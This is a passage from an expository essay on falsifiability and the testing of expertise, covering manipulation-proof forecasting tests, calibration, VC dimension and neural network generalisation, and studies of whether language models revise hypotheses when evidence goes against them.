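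Raising the fine does not help. At d = 12, an ignorant Bob expects −0.2 and declines, but so does an informed Bob who has seen equal numbers of all ten colours. Requiring Bob to rule out three colours does not help either. A random choice of three fails 3 times in 10, which is also the most that an informed Bob risks by ruling out the three rarest. Any fine that every informed expert would accept is therefore also acceptable to an ignorant one.

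Alice could tell an informed Bob from an ignorant one if she knew that at least one of the ten colours was missing. An informed Bob could name a missing colour without risking the fine, whether she set it at 12 or 1,000, while an ignorant Bob would have a 1 in 10 chance of paying it. Einstein's prediction for the 1919 eclipse was more like this case, because physicists expected a law of nature to fix the bending of starlight exactly. Informed and ignorant people are hardest to tell apart when even a perfect expert could offer only probabilities.

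### Forbidding a little, at random

With a single ball, Alice has very little evidence, but in the main theorem of *Falsifiability* she has an endless supply. A theory now assigns a probability to the next observation after any past record, and it must rule out some continuation of every record. The theorem states that for any reward u and any fine d, however large, Bob can choose at random among such theories so that his expected payoff is positive on every possible sequence of observations.

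Coin tosses show how this works. Bob divides the future into blocks of 10 tosses, then 11, then 12 and so on. For each block he picks one exact sequence of heads and tails at random, and his theory says that this sequence will not occur in that block. The theory stays falsifiable forever, because there is always another block ahead with a forbidden sequence. But whatever the coin does, the first block has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the sequence Bob picked for it, the second a 1 in 2,048 chance, and so on. The chance that any block ever matches is at most

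1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + … = 1/512

With a reward of 1 and a fine of 100, Bob's expected payoff is at least 1 − 100/512, or about 0.80. If Alice raises the fine to 10,000, he can start with blocks of 20 tosses. His risk of being fined is then at most 1 in 524,288, and his expected payoff is at least 0.98.

Olszewski and Sandroni made several assumptions as unfavourable to Bob as they could. Alice never runs out of data and never stops testing, Bob minds a fine in the distant future as much as one today, and he always considers the worst possible data. If he profits under these conditions, he also profits under milder ones. Other assumptions help him. He makes his random choice once, in secret, Alice sees only the resulting theory, and the data cannot depend on what he picked. He also assumes the worst about the data but not about his own random choice. If he thought the world would produce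 whatever his theory ruled out, he would decline.

A follower of Popper could object that Bob's theories forbid almost nothing, and that Alice should demand theories with more content. That demand would make things harder for Bob, but it would also exclude honest experts on subjects such as the weather, who may know the true probabilities and still be unable to rule out much.

### Rewards for agreement and fines for disagreement

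Olszewski and Sandroni then compared two broader kinds of contract. In a verification contract, Bob may pay a fee when he delivers his theory, but after that he can only receive money, as a reward when the data agree with the theory. In a refutation contract, Alice may pay Bob at the start, but after that he can only lose money, when the data disagree with the theory. The demand for a falsifiable theory, with its fine, is a refutation contract.

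No verification contract can separate informed experts from ignorant ones if the payments are bounded and those in the distant future are small. The proof uses a game between Nature and Bob, an expert who knows nothing. If Nature had to reveal its probabilities first, Bob could announce them as his theory and earn whatever an informed expert would earn. By the minimax theorem in game theory, under certain conditions, a player who can randomise does not need to see the opponent's move first. Bob therefore has a random way of choosing theories that protects him whatever the data are. By a related result, he would rather do this than become informed, even if becoming informed cost very little.

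Some refutation contracts do separate the two. *Falsifiability* gives an example using Popper's swans. Suppose Alice pays Bob 0.1 for any theory about the colours of the swans she will see. She uses his theory to calculate a number m such that, if the theory is right, she has at most a 5 percent chance of seeing m or more white swans and then, eventually, one of another colour. For a theory that gives each swan a 99 percent chance of being white, m is 299. Bob pays a fine of 1 if she sees such a sequence.

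An informed Bob expects a payoff of at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so he accepts. An ignorant Bob can choose a theory at random, but for any method of choosing, there is some number of swans so large that his theory has at least a 90 percent chance of having a smaller m. If the first black swan appears only after that many white ones, he expects a payoff of at most 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so he declines if he considers the worst case. The minimax argument fails here because the first black swan can always appear later than he allowed for.

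This contract works only if Bob worries about fines that may come very late. If he announces that each swan has a 99.9999999 percent chance of being white, m is about three billion, and Alice can't fine him until she has seen that many swans. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that every test that seldom rejects the true probabilities has this problem. Bob can choose any number of observations in advance and pick his theory at random in a way that will probably pass the test through all of them. Penalising disagreement therefore does differ from rewarding agreement, but the difference offers little protection to a tester who needs an answer within a lifetime.

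Alice can get an answer sooner if she excludes some theories at the start. In one case that Olszewski and Sandroni analyse, she rejects any theory whose forecasts stay too close to 50 percent. She passes the others only if they make the data many times as probable as a fair coin would. With enough data, an informed expert will probably pass, while an ignorant one can no longer guarantee a pass regardless of the data. But if the process really does behave like a fair coin, Alice has excluded the true theory.

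*Claim Validation* (2014) reaches a related conclusion about general claims such as "All swans are white". Experts can avoid rejection if they are allowed to remain sceptical however much evidence supports a claim. But Alice can test and reject experts if she requires them to accept that well-supported claims are probably true. If every expert had to say, after 1,000 white swans, that the rest would probably be white too, Bob could not put off the risk of rejection until the three billionth swan. But this requirement would force a true expert who knew that black swans were coming to say something false.

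### An expert who can find out more

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) replied that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if an informed expert can gather more information. In their example, the reward is 250, the fine is 600, and an experiment costs the expert 50. An informed expert can expect to gain at least 50, while an ignorant one expects to lose 50.

An urn with only two colours gives the same figures. An ignorant Bob who names one of them at random is wrong half the time. Suppose that an informed Bob can run an experiment that correctly indicates the colour of the next ball three times out of four. Their expected payoffs are:

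- ignorant: 250 − 600 × 1/2 = −50
- informed, after the experiment: 250 − 50 − 600 × 1/4 = 50

Without the experiment, an informed Bob who had seen equal numbers of both colours would also expect a payoff of −50 and decline. In the urn with ten colours, experts in this position prevented Alice from raising the fine. With the experiment, they can improve their chances before committing, so a higher fine no longer drives them away.

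The argument works only if the ignorant Bob cannot run the experiment or understand its result. If he could buy the same information for 50, he would also expect 50. The assumption is reasonable when the experiment requires skill, such as taking usable photographs of an eclipse, but not when anyone can pay a laboratory to run it.

The contract deters people who know they are ignorant, but not those who sincerely believe a worthless theory. In the example with two colours, anyone who thinks that one of them has less than about a 42 percent chance of coming out will accept the contract, whether or not they are right. Adler, who was sure of his diagnosis of a child he had never seen, might well have signed it.

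### Well-calibrated forecasts without knowledge

Bob has to deliver his whole theory before any data arrive. A weather forecaster has an easier task, because she can learn from her mistakes each day. People often judge forecasters by their calibration, for example whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days when they gave a 30 percent chance.

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can be well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, as long as she can randomise her forecasts. If she can't, an adversary who controls the weather can make her forecasts badly calibrated by making it rain whenever she gives a chance of rain below 50 percent and keeping it dry otherwise.

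In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster (1999) gives a simple method. The forecaster states the chance of rain using only a few values, such as 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent, each standing for a range of ten percentage points. If one of these values has been accurate so far, she uses it again. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring values where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one, and chooses between them at random.

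Suppose she has said "35 percent" on 100 days, of which 50 were wet, and "45 percent" on another 100, of which 30 were wet. The two ranges meet at 40 percent, so "35" has 10 wet days too many and "45" has 10 too few. She tosses a coin to decide which to say today. If it rains, saying "45" reduces its error by 0.6 of a day, and saying "35" increases its error by the same amount. If it stays dry, saying "35" reduces its error by 0.4, and saying "45" increases its error by 0.4. On average these changes cancel out whether or not it rains, so the errors shrink as a proportion of all the days.

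Good calibration is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of weather that alternates between dry and wet days. A forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing about tomorrow. Forecasts of 10 percent before every dry day and 90 percent before every wet one would be slightly miscalibrated but far more useful.

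The Brier score does distinguish the two. It is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. It is also the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, and lower is better for all three. The refinement score measures how well the forecaster has sorted the days into groups with different weather.

| Forecasts for alternating weather | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
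|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 percent before dry days, 90 percent before wet ones | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

For this reason, *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart) recommends using the Brier score to identify expertise. Anyone can correct a good forecaster's calibration by replacing each of her forecasts with the frequency of rain on earlier days when she gave the same forecast. But this relies on how she sorted the days, which takes knowledge. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the weakness of calibration extends beyond the Brier score. Forecasts that are calibrated by that measure are also calibrated under every other bounded scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts.

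Even the Brier score can't show that a single forecaster is an expert. A score of 0.25 is poor for alternating weather, but it is the best anyone can expect when forecasting a fair coin. Alice therefore needs something to compare the score with, such as a rival's.

*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) uses this idea in a contract that works with only one observation. The contract pays each expert their own accuracy score minus the rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert can expect at least the bonus, since no rival can expect to do better than the true probabilities. A cautious, ignorant expert has to consider that the rival may be informed. Suppose he thinks the true chance of rain could be 20 or 80 percent. His safest forecast is 50 percent, which leaves him an expected 0.18 behind a rival who knows the truth, by the contract's accuracy measure.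 With a bonus of 0.1, he would decline the contract. (The paper's proof sets the bonus at 0.36 in such a case, which is too high to deter him, but the argument works for any bonus below 0.18.) The contract also depends on the experts being uncertain about each other. If two ignorant experts agree to give identical forecasts, both collect the bonus every time.

### Testing a theory and testing its author

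Bob's theory is falsifiable even though he chose it at random. Once he has declared green impossible, a green ball refutes him as decisively as it would refute an expert. His theory therefore meets the criterion Popper proposed for theories, but the results show that Alice can't use that criterion to tell informed people from ignorant ones. Suppose she thinks Bob is as likely to be informed as ignorant, and then draws a ball of a colour he did not rule out. An ignorant Bob had a 90 percent chance of passing this test, and an informed one had between 90 and 100 percent, so the probability that he is informed rises to at most 53 percent.

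A stricter criterion for theories doesn't necessarily screen out people who know nothing either. In *Tractable Falsifiability*, Ronen Gradwohl and Eran Shmaya propose that whenever an observation contradicts a theory, there should be a short proof of the contradiction. Suppose a theory says that a large herd consists of three families whose members never fight their own relatives. A record of fights contradicts the theory if every way of dividing the herd into three families leaves some family with two members that fought each other. If four animals have all fought one another, the proof is short, because two of them would have to be in the same family. For other records, nobody knows a method that always yields a short proof, and it may take an enormous search to show that no division works.

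The requirement is sensible, because a fine is no threat to Bob if nobody can show that he owes it. But the requirement would not catch him in the urn example, where a single green ball is enough to show that he owes the fine.

Alice could learn more by asking Bob for his reasons. The models define a theory by its predictions alone, so an informed expert and a lucky guesser can submit the same theory. Scientists usually have to explain how they reached a prediction. Le Verrier could show other astronomers the calculation he used to predict Neptune's position, but if Bob knew nothing and had ruled out green at random, he would have to admit it or invent a reason that Alice could check. The results are therefore most worrying when nobody can inspect a forecaster's methods.

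## Measuring how much a theory or a model could fit

Bob's theories about coin tosses were falsifiable, but they ruled out only one of the 1,024 or more possible sequences in each block. Researchers in machine learning, which uses computers to find rules in data, measure this kind of weakness by how many different patterns of data a class of rules could fit, which they call the capacity of the class. When the capacity is high, a good fit is usually little evidence for the rule. Yet modern neural networks have an enormous capacity and still do well on new data, and researchers disagree about why.

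### A line and a curve through five points

Suppose someone measures a quantity at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets 1.2, 1.9, 3.1, 3.8 and 5.2. The best straight line misses each value by less than 0.25 and predicts about 6.0 at x = 6 and 7.0 at x = 7. A fourth-degree curve, with terms up to x⁴, passes exactly through all five points, but it predicts 10.7 at x = 6 and 25.9 at x = 7. If the true relationship is a straight line and the deviations from it are measurement error, the curve has fitted the errors too, which is called overfitting.

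Whatever five values are measured at five different places, some fourth-degree curve passes through all of them, so its perfect fit was guaranteed before anyone measured anything. Most sets of five values do not lie close to any straight line, so the line could easily have failed to fit.

### Shattering

A classifier is a rule that gives each point one of two labels, such as plus or minus. A class of classifiers "shatters" a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some member of the class gets all the labels right. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. The class needs to shatter only one set of that size, not all of them.

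A straight line in a plane can label points plus on one side and minus on the other. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce each of them. With any four points, there is at least one labelling that no line can produce. If the points are the corners of a square, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore three.

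The number of adjustable quantities can be a poor guide to capacity. The waves sin(bx) have only one, b, but their VC dimension is infinite. Suppose a point is labelled plus where the wave is above zero and minus where it is below. With b = 1011π, the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are labelled minus, plus and minus. The tens digit of 1011 controls the first point, the hundreds digit the second and the thousands digit the third, with 1 for minus and 0 for plus. Adding digits extends the method to 0.0001 and as many further points as we like. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) states that these waves can shatter any finite set of points. This is too strong, because no wave in the family is above zero at 1, 2 and 4 and below zero at 3.

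Balduzzi, in *Falsification and future performance*, connects capacity with Popper by counting the labellings that a class rules out. For 100 points, no three of them in line, straight lines can produce 9,902 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings. A standard result uses such counts to limit how often a classifier will be wrong about new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the sample + 2.04 √(V/n) + 0.83 √[(1 + log₂(1/δ))/n]

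where n is the number of cases in the sample and V is the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings the class can produce. The cases must be independent, and the new ones must come from the same source. If a line perfectly separates 10,000 cases, it will, with 95 percent confidence, be wrong about at most 12 percent of new ones. If the class can produce every labelling, V equals n and the limit is more than 200 percent. As Balduzzi notes, there is then no guarantee, however well the classifier fits.

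This gives researchers a reason to prefer simple classes without assuming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that researchers must give up some fit for simplicity if they want the error on their sample to be a reliable guide to the true error. If the simple class is wrong for the problem, they can find out, because the error on the sample will probably be high.

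### Where Popper's dimension differs

Popper's "dimension" of a theory is the number d such that no d observations can contradict the theory but some d + 1 observations can. For the theory that a straight line separates the pluses from the minuses, d is two, because three points in a row labelled plus, minus, plus refute it. Popper's measure resembles the VC dimension, but it depends on the smallest set of points that can refute the theory, while the VC dimension depends on the largest set that the theory can fit however the points are labelled.

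| Class of rules | Popper's dimension | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Lines separating points in a plane | 2 | 3 |
| Planes separating points in space | 2 | 4 |
| Waves of the form sin(bx) | at most 3 | infinite |

Popper didn't apply his definition consistently. He gave "All planets move in ellipses" a dimension of five, which is how many numbers it takes to specify an ellipse in a plane. Corfield and colleagues point out that the dimension is really two, because no ellipse passes through three points in a straight line. If measurements are never exact, it is three, since no ellipse comes near some arrangements of four points. Popper also called sine curves simple, apparently without asking how many observations it would take to refute them.

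The two approaches also treat scope differently. For Popper, extending a law from planets to all heavenly bodies makes it more falsifiable. But applying a class of classifiers to more kinds of cases may raise its VC dimension and cannot lower it, because there are more sets of points the class might shatter.

Seldin and Schölkopf (2013), in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, suggest that the measures differ because falsification is an active search for counterexamples, while most statistical learning is passive. Suppose someone claims that a plane separates women from men by weight, height and waist size. Corfield and colleagues imagine a follower of Popper who has found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. He then looks for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm, who would refute the claim because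 the man would lie on a straight line between the two women. A statistical learner doesn't choose which people to observe. If such women are rare, the plane may still classify most people correctly, and the guarantee covers only the average error. Seldin and Schölkopf find a closer match to Popper in a branch of learning theory where the learner chooses a case and asks for its label.

### Networks that fit random labels

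A neural network computes its output using many adjustable values, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one. The Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, learned the training labels perfectly both times. On new images, it was right 86 percent of the time after training on the true labels and 10 percent after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing.

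Learning the random labels took only slightly longer than learning the true ones. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and one reached 95 percent accuracy on about a million random labels from a thousand categories. Zhang and colleagues had turned off the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting. Turning them on raised Inception's accuracy with true labels to 89 percent, so the techniques helped but were not the main reason the network did well.

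They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n points with d coordinates each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, it needs 103,072 parameters, far fewer than Inception has. Such networks rule out no labelling of a data set this size, so the guarantee based on counting labellings is empty. This doesn't make VC theory wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a guarantee can hold for every possible source of data exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Such a guarantee must cover the worst case, and photographs with true labels are easier than that.

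### A preference instead of a prohibition

According to Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a class can safely include very complicated rules if the learner prefers simple ones. His example is a high-degree polynomial trained to minimise

misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers cost more. If the data lie on a straight line, the result is nearly a straight line. If they are noise, the polynomial can still fit them by using the expensive terms. Wilson compared a fifteenth-degree polynomial of this kind with a second-degree one and an ordinary fifteenth-degree one. On three problems, and with every amount of data tried, it did at least as well as the better of the two.

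An old theorem shows why a preference can be enough. Before seeing the data, the researcher gives each rule h a prior weight P(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A rule with a large weight gets a tight limit, however many other rules the class contains. One way to choose the weights is to agree on a code for writing rules down and give each k-bit rule the weight 2⁻ᵏ. If a 1,000-bit rule fits 50,000 images perfectly, then with 95 percent confidence it will be wrong about at most 8 percent of new images. Memorising random labels for those images takes about 166,000 bits, for which the formula gives a limit above 100 percent. So the theorem, unlike the VC dimension, distinguishes between the two networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

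PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a whole distribution over rules, with a penalty that grows as training moves the distribution away from the prior. They are closely related to the marginal likelihood, which is lower when a model spreads more of its probability over data that did not occur. Wilson cites one such bound, which shows with 95 percent confidence that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

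### What is still in dispute

A bound can be correct without explaining much. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) shows that many PAC-Bayes bounds can be tight only if the prior already gives enough weight to rules that do well. Researchers often obtain such a prior by training on part of the data. The resulting guarantee is usually about as good as the one they would get by testing that first trained model on the remaining data. The bound then doesn't explain why the first round of training succeeded.

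*Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile such measures are, raises a similar doubt about bounds that depend on compressing a network. These bounds may reflect the compression method more than the original network. In one case, the measure of complexity hardly changed as the training set grew. A bound based on the marginal likelihood did better, ranking three image collections correctly by difficulty. This supports Wilson's general approach more than it supports any particular bound. If a trained network has a short description, that explains why it also does well on new images, but not why training found such a network.

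Many researchers credit good generalisation to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The rival "volume hypothesis" is that most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise well, so even a random choice among them would usually work. Wilson leans towards this view. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proved in a simplified setting that random choice generalises worse as networks become wider and better as they become deeper. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found in experiments on networks with binary weights that the advantage of gradient methods generally shrank as the training set grew. Earlier experiments may therefore have disagreed because they used different amounts of data.

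Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random choice works when a much smaller network could also explain the data. If the small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n examples, the error is at most roughly

wdWD / n

ignoring logarithms and some constants. The reason is that the large network can imitate the small one in a vast number of ways, and these outnumber the settings that fit the data but generalise badly. The result is important because it needs no help from the training method. But the limit still rises with the size of the large network, so it doesn't explain why adding parameters often improves performance. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which a network stores the noise it has fitted in ways that don't affect its output on test data.

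A preference for simple rules helps predict the labels of photographs because those labels depend on regularities that a fairly simple rule can capture. It would not help anyone predict random labels. Wilson thinks most natural data have such regularities, which is plausible, but this is an empirical claim that no theorem about learning can establish.

### The architecture and the trained model

A neural network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, determines which rules it could compute, and training selects one of them. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the selected rule as a collection of universal statements, one for each possible input, of the form "anything with these features has this label". An example with those features but a different label would falsify the statement.

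No training labels could have refuted the claim that some setting of Inception's weights fits them. But the network that learned random labels gave a definite answer for every new photograph, and about nine out of ten of those answers were wrong. Critics who call neural networks unfalsifiable because they can fit anything are therefore right about many architectures, but not about trained models.

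Testing a trained model doesn't require a theory of why it generalises. If it classifies 10,000 new images from the same source, a standard inequality shows, with 95 percent confidence, that its true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above its error on the test, however many parameters it has. This holds only if the engineers didn't use those images to choose the model. If they try 50 models on the images and report the best score, they are doing the same thing as the supplier who tested five samples of light bulbs and reported one. If they retrain a model after it fails, they have a new model, and they can't test it with the images that exposed the failure.

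### Do trained models predict or accommodate?

Engineers call any output of a trained model a "prediction". Pizzochero and Ratti ask whether these outputs are predictions in the philosophical sense. They adapt White's definitions, which depend on whether the theorist built the theory to fit the result. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it did not. They argue that training selects a model for the patterns in its data, not for individual inputs, so even a correct output for a new input is an accommodation if the input contains only familiar patterns.

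Pizzochero and Ratti discuss networks trained to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small images of tissue from one Dutch hospital. On new slides from the same hospital, the average AUC was 0.98, which means that when a cancerous image was paired with a healthy one, the networks rated the healthy one more likely to be cancerous about 2 percent of the time. At a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, the AUC was 0.94, an error rate of about 6 percent. Pizzochero and Ratti class the successes at the first hospital as pure accommodation, at least in the ideal case where new slides are produced exactly like the old ones. They class the successes at the second hospital as a mixture of accommodation and prediction, because the signs of cancer were familiar but the staining was not. In a pure prediction, the new images would share no patterns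 with the training data, so a network could be right only by luck.

To place outputs between these extremes, they measured how far each new image lay from the most similar training images in one network's internal representation. Their score runs from 0 for pure accommodation to 1 for pure prediction. Using the ten most similar training images, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. They repeated this with ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter protein model, on 300 proteins that entered a database about five years after the model's training data. The median score for correct answers was 0.17. They conclude that most successful outputs of such models are closer to accommodation than to prediction.

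The score only weakly supports the conclusion that the successes at the second hospital were mostly accommodation. Correct answers at the first hospital, which should be pure accommodation, had almost the same scores as those at the second. Depending on the number of neighbours, the medians ran from 0.10 to 0.18 at the first and from 0.10 to 0.19 at the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take this similarity as further evidence of accommodation. But a network that has learned to ignore staining will represent images from both hospitals in much the same way, so a low score may mean that the network found the right pattern, not that the second hospital was an easy test. They also advise using the score only for comparisons, so a low value cannot by itself show that accommodation predominates.

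Their definition of prediction is also very strict. Anyone who predicts successfully, except by luck, relies on something that old and new cases have in common. Le Verrier found Neptune by assuming that it obeyed the same law of gravity as the known planets. In reply to a similar objection about general relativity, Pizzochero and Ratti say principles that did not come from the data helped to select the theory, whereas the constraints on a network are generic. This difference is real but one of degree. Einstein drew on the observation that all bodies fall at the same rate when he formulated his equivalence principle, and engineers often design image networks to look for the same features in every part of a picture.

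Calling success on new images from the same hospital "accommodation" also hides the difference that Zhang and colleagues found between a network that had learned something general and one that had memorised. Both networks fitted the training labels perfectly, and they differed only on new images from the same source. A network that had only memorised would probably have failed on such images, so they are a severe test of the claim that a network will work on more images of the same kind.

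Pizzochero and Ratti are right that this test cannot show what the network has learned. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining could also have passed, but it would probably have done much worse at the second hospital. They therefore think success on unfamiliar kinds of data should raise confidence in a model, even if that success counts mostly as accommodation. This is good advice whatever the success is called, but two Dutch hospitals are a small sample. A hospital with a different scanner would still need to test the network on its own slides.

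## Do language models give up a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it?

Unlike an image network, which only has to label the picture in front of it, a language model can propose a hypothesis, choose an experiment, read the result and propose something else, all without any change to its weights. Researchers can therefore test whether it abandons a hypothesis that has failed. A model may never look for contrary evidence, may see such evidence and leave its answer unchanged, or may explain the evidence away. Studies have found all three failures, but many of the studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the results vary so much between models that they are a poor guide to a model nobody has tested.

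### The 2-4-6 game

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. An experimenter told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two will naturally try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear that both fit, and become more confident of the wrong rule. Trying 1-2-3 would refute the suspicion, because it fits the rule without going up by two.

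Only six people announced the correct rule on their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it. On average, those six had tested 1.79 sets that didn't fit their current hypothesis for every set that did. For the others, the ratio was 0.24.

This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes. But in 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a positive test, one where the hypothesis predicts a yes, can also refute the hypothesis. Suppose the player thinks the numbers must increase, but the true rule is that they must be even and go up by two. If the player tries 1-2-3, which fits the suspected rule, the answer is no and the hypothesis is refuted. Positive tests are useless only if everything that fits the hypothesis also fits the true rule, as when someone guesses "up by two" in Wason's game.

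In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play similar games with a range of hidden rules. They tested eleven set-ups using models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three sizes of Qwen3, each with and without a "thinking" mode that reasons at length before answering. A model stated its current guess before every test, and a program checked whether the set of numbers it proposed fitted that guess. In all eleven set-ups, models proposed more sets that fitted their guess than sets that broke it, with between 0.14 and 0.72 breaking sets for every fitting one. The success rate for finding the rule within 45 turns ranged from 6 percent for the smallest Qwen3 without thinking to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

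Set-ups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio is an imperfect measure of good testing. The largest Qwen3 solved 33 percent of games with thinking turned off and 41 percent with it turned on, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Positive tests were also sometimes the right choice. One group of rules included both "all the numbers are prime" and "at least one number is prime". If the first is the true rule and a model guesses the second, only a positive test can show the guess is wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reports that a high share of positive tests strongly predicts failure, but its games were designed so that positive tests would rarely refute anything.

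Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the player picks a property of the last set and proposes a set with the opposite property. Under the second, the player looks for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. They report that such prompts raised average success from 42 to 56 percent, figures that match the average for the six set-ups with thinking. In the five without thinking, the first instruction raised average success from about 19 to 25 percent, and the second lowered it to about 13 percent.

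### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

A model that asks for the right evidence may still not change its mind. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how far models depart from the martingale property, under which a Bayesian's beliefs do not drift in a predictable direction. They recorded the probability b that a model expressed at one point in its reasoning and the change Δb that followed, and then fitted a straight line to the results from many questions:

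Δb = M × b + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise more, or fall less, than beliefs that start low. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

Suppose a model's first estimates on four questions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its later estimates are 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. The change rises by 0.04 for each 0.2 rise in the first estimate, so M is 0.04/0.2, or 0.2. If the changes were unrelated to the first estimates, M would be about zero.

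He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, all from 2024 or 2025. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The averages, measured per step of reasoning, were:

- 0.037 for forecasts of real events
- 0.086 for decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper
- 0.103 for contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView

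Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When a model debated a copy of itself about forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none was clearly different from zero.

A model that ignored all evidence would never change its estimates, so it would score exactly zero despite being completely stubborn. A positive score may not indicate stubbornness either, because a model whose first estimates are too cautious should become bolder as it reasons. If that explained the scores, larger ones should go with better forecasts, but He and colleagues found the opposite. Set-ups with scores near zero forecast slightly better than someone who always says 50 percent, while those with scores around 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation across set-ups, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors. They found no such link for conference papers, and opinions have no agreed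 answers to check against, so overly cautious first estimates could still explain the scores where they were highest.

It is also unclear whether these numbers represent beliefs. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated how confident it sounded. Its estimates correlated fairly well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72, on fewer than 200 passages each). But a model's text may sound more confident towards the end because persuasive writing usually does. He and colleagues therefore claim to measure only expressed belief, which is what matters to someone reading the answer.

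Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, avoided this problem by asking questions with definite answers. A model might be told that Kitylus are normally heavy and that a certain object is a Kitylu, and then that this object is an exception. The invented words prevent models from answering from memory, and a program works out the correct answer after each new fact. They tested nine models, ranging from Llama 3.1, released in 2024, to GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemma 4. For each model, they took its accuracy when a new fact supported a conclusion it had just accepted and subtracted its accuracy when a new fact defeated one.

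On puzzles about general rules and exceptions, this gap was 0.94 for GPT-5.1, which answered correctly after 3.5 percent of the defeating facts. It was below 0.1 for three of the four Gemma 4 models, though one of those three had a gap of 0.26 when the researchers changed the order of the questions. On puzzles about properties that categories inherit from larger categories, GPT-5.1's gap was only 0.25. How much a model resists contrary evidence therefore depends heavily on the task.

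Some models labelled a fact as counting against a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20 percent of the time. These were errors because the puzzles' rules determine whether a conclusion still holds. Outside the puzzles, keeping the conclusion could be reasonable, since a failed prediction can weaken a theory that remains probable.

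Sadhu and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, both with and without extended thinking, which reduced its gap from 0.67 to 0.01. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its gap was 0.67. Thinking for longer can evidently remove the problem, but it doesn't always.

### Research agents and altered data

A puzzle about Kitylus gives a model no reason to doubt what it reads. In research, the data may be wrong and the model may already know the answer, so it is harder to say when an agent should change its mind. (An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running experiments.)

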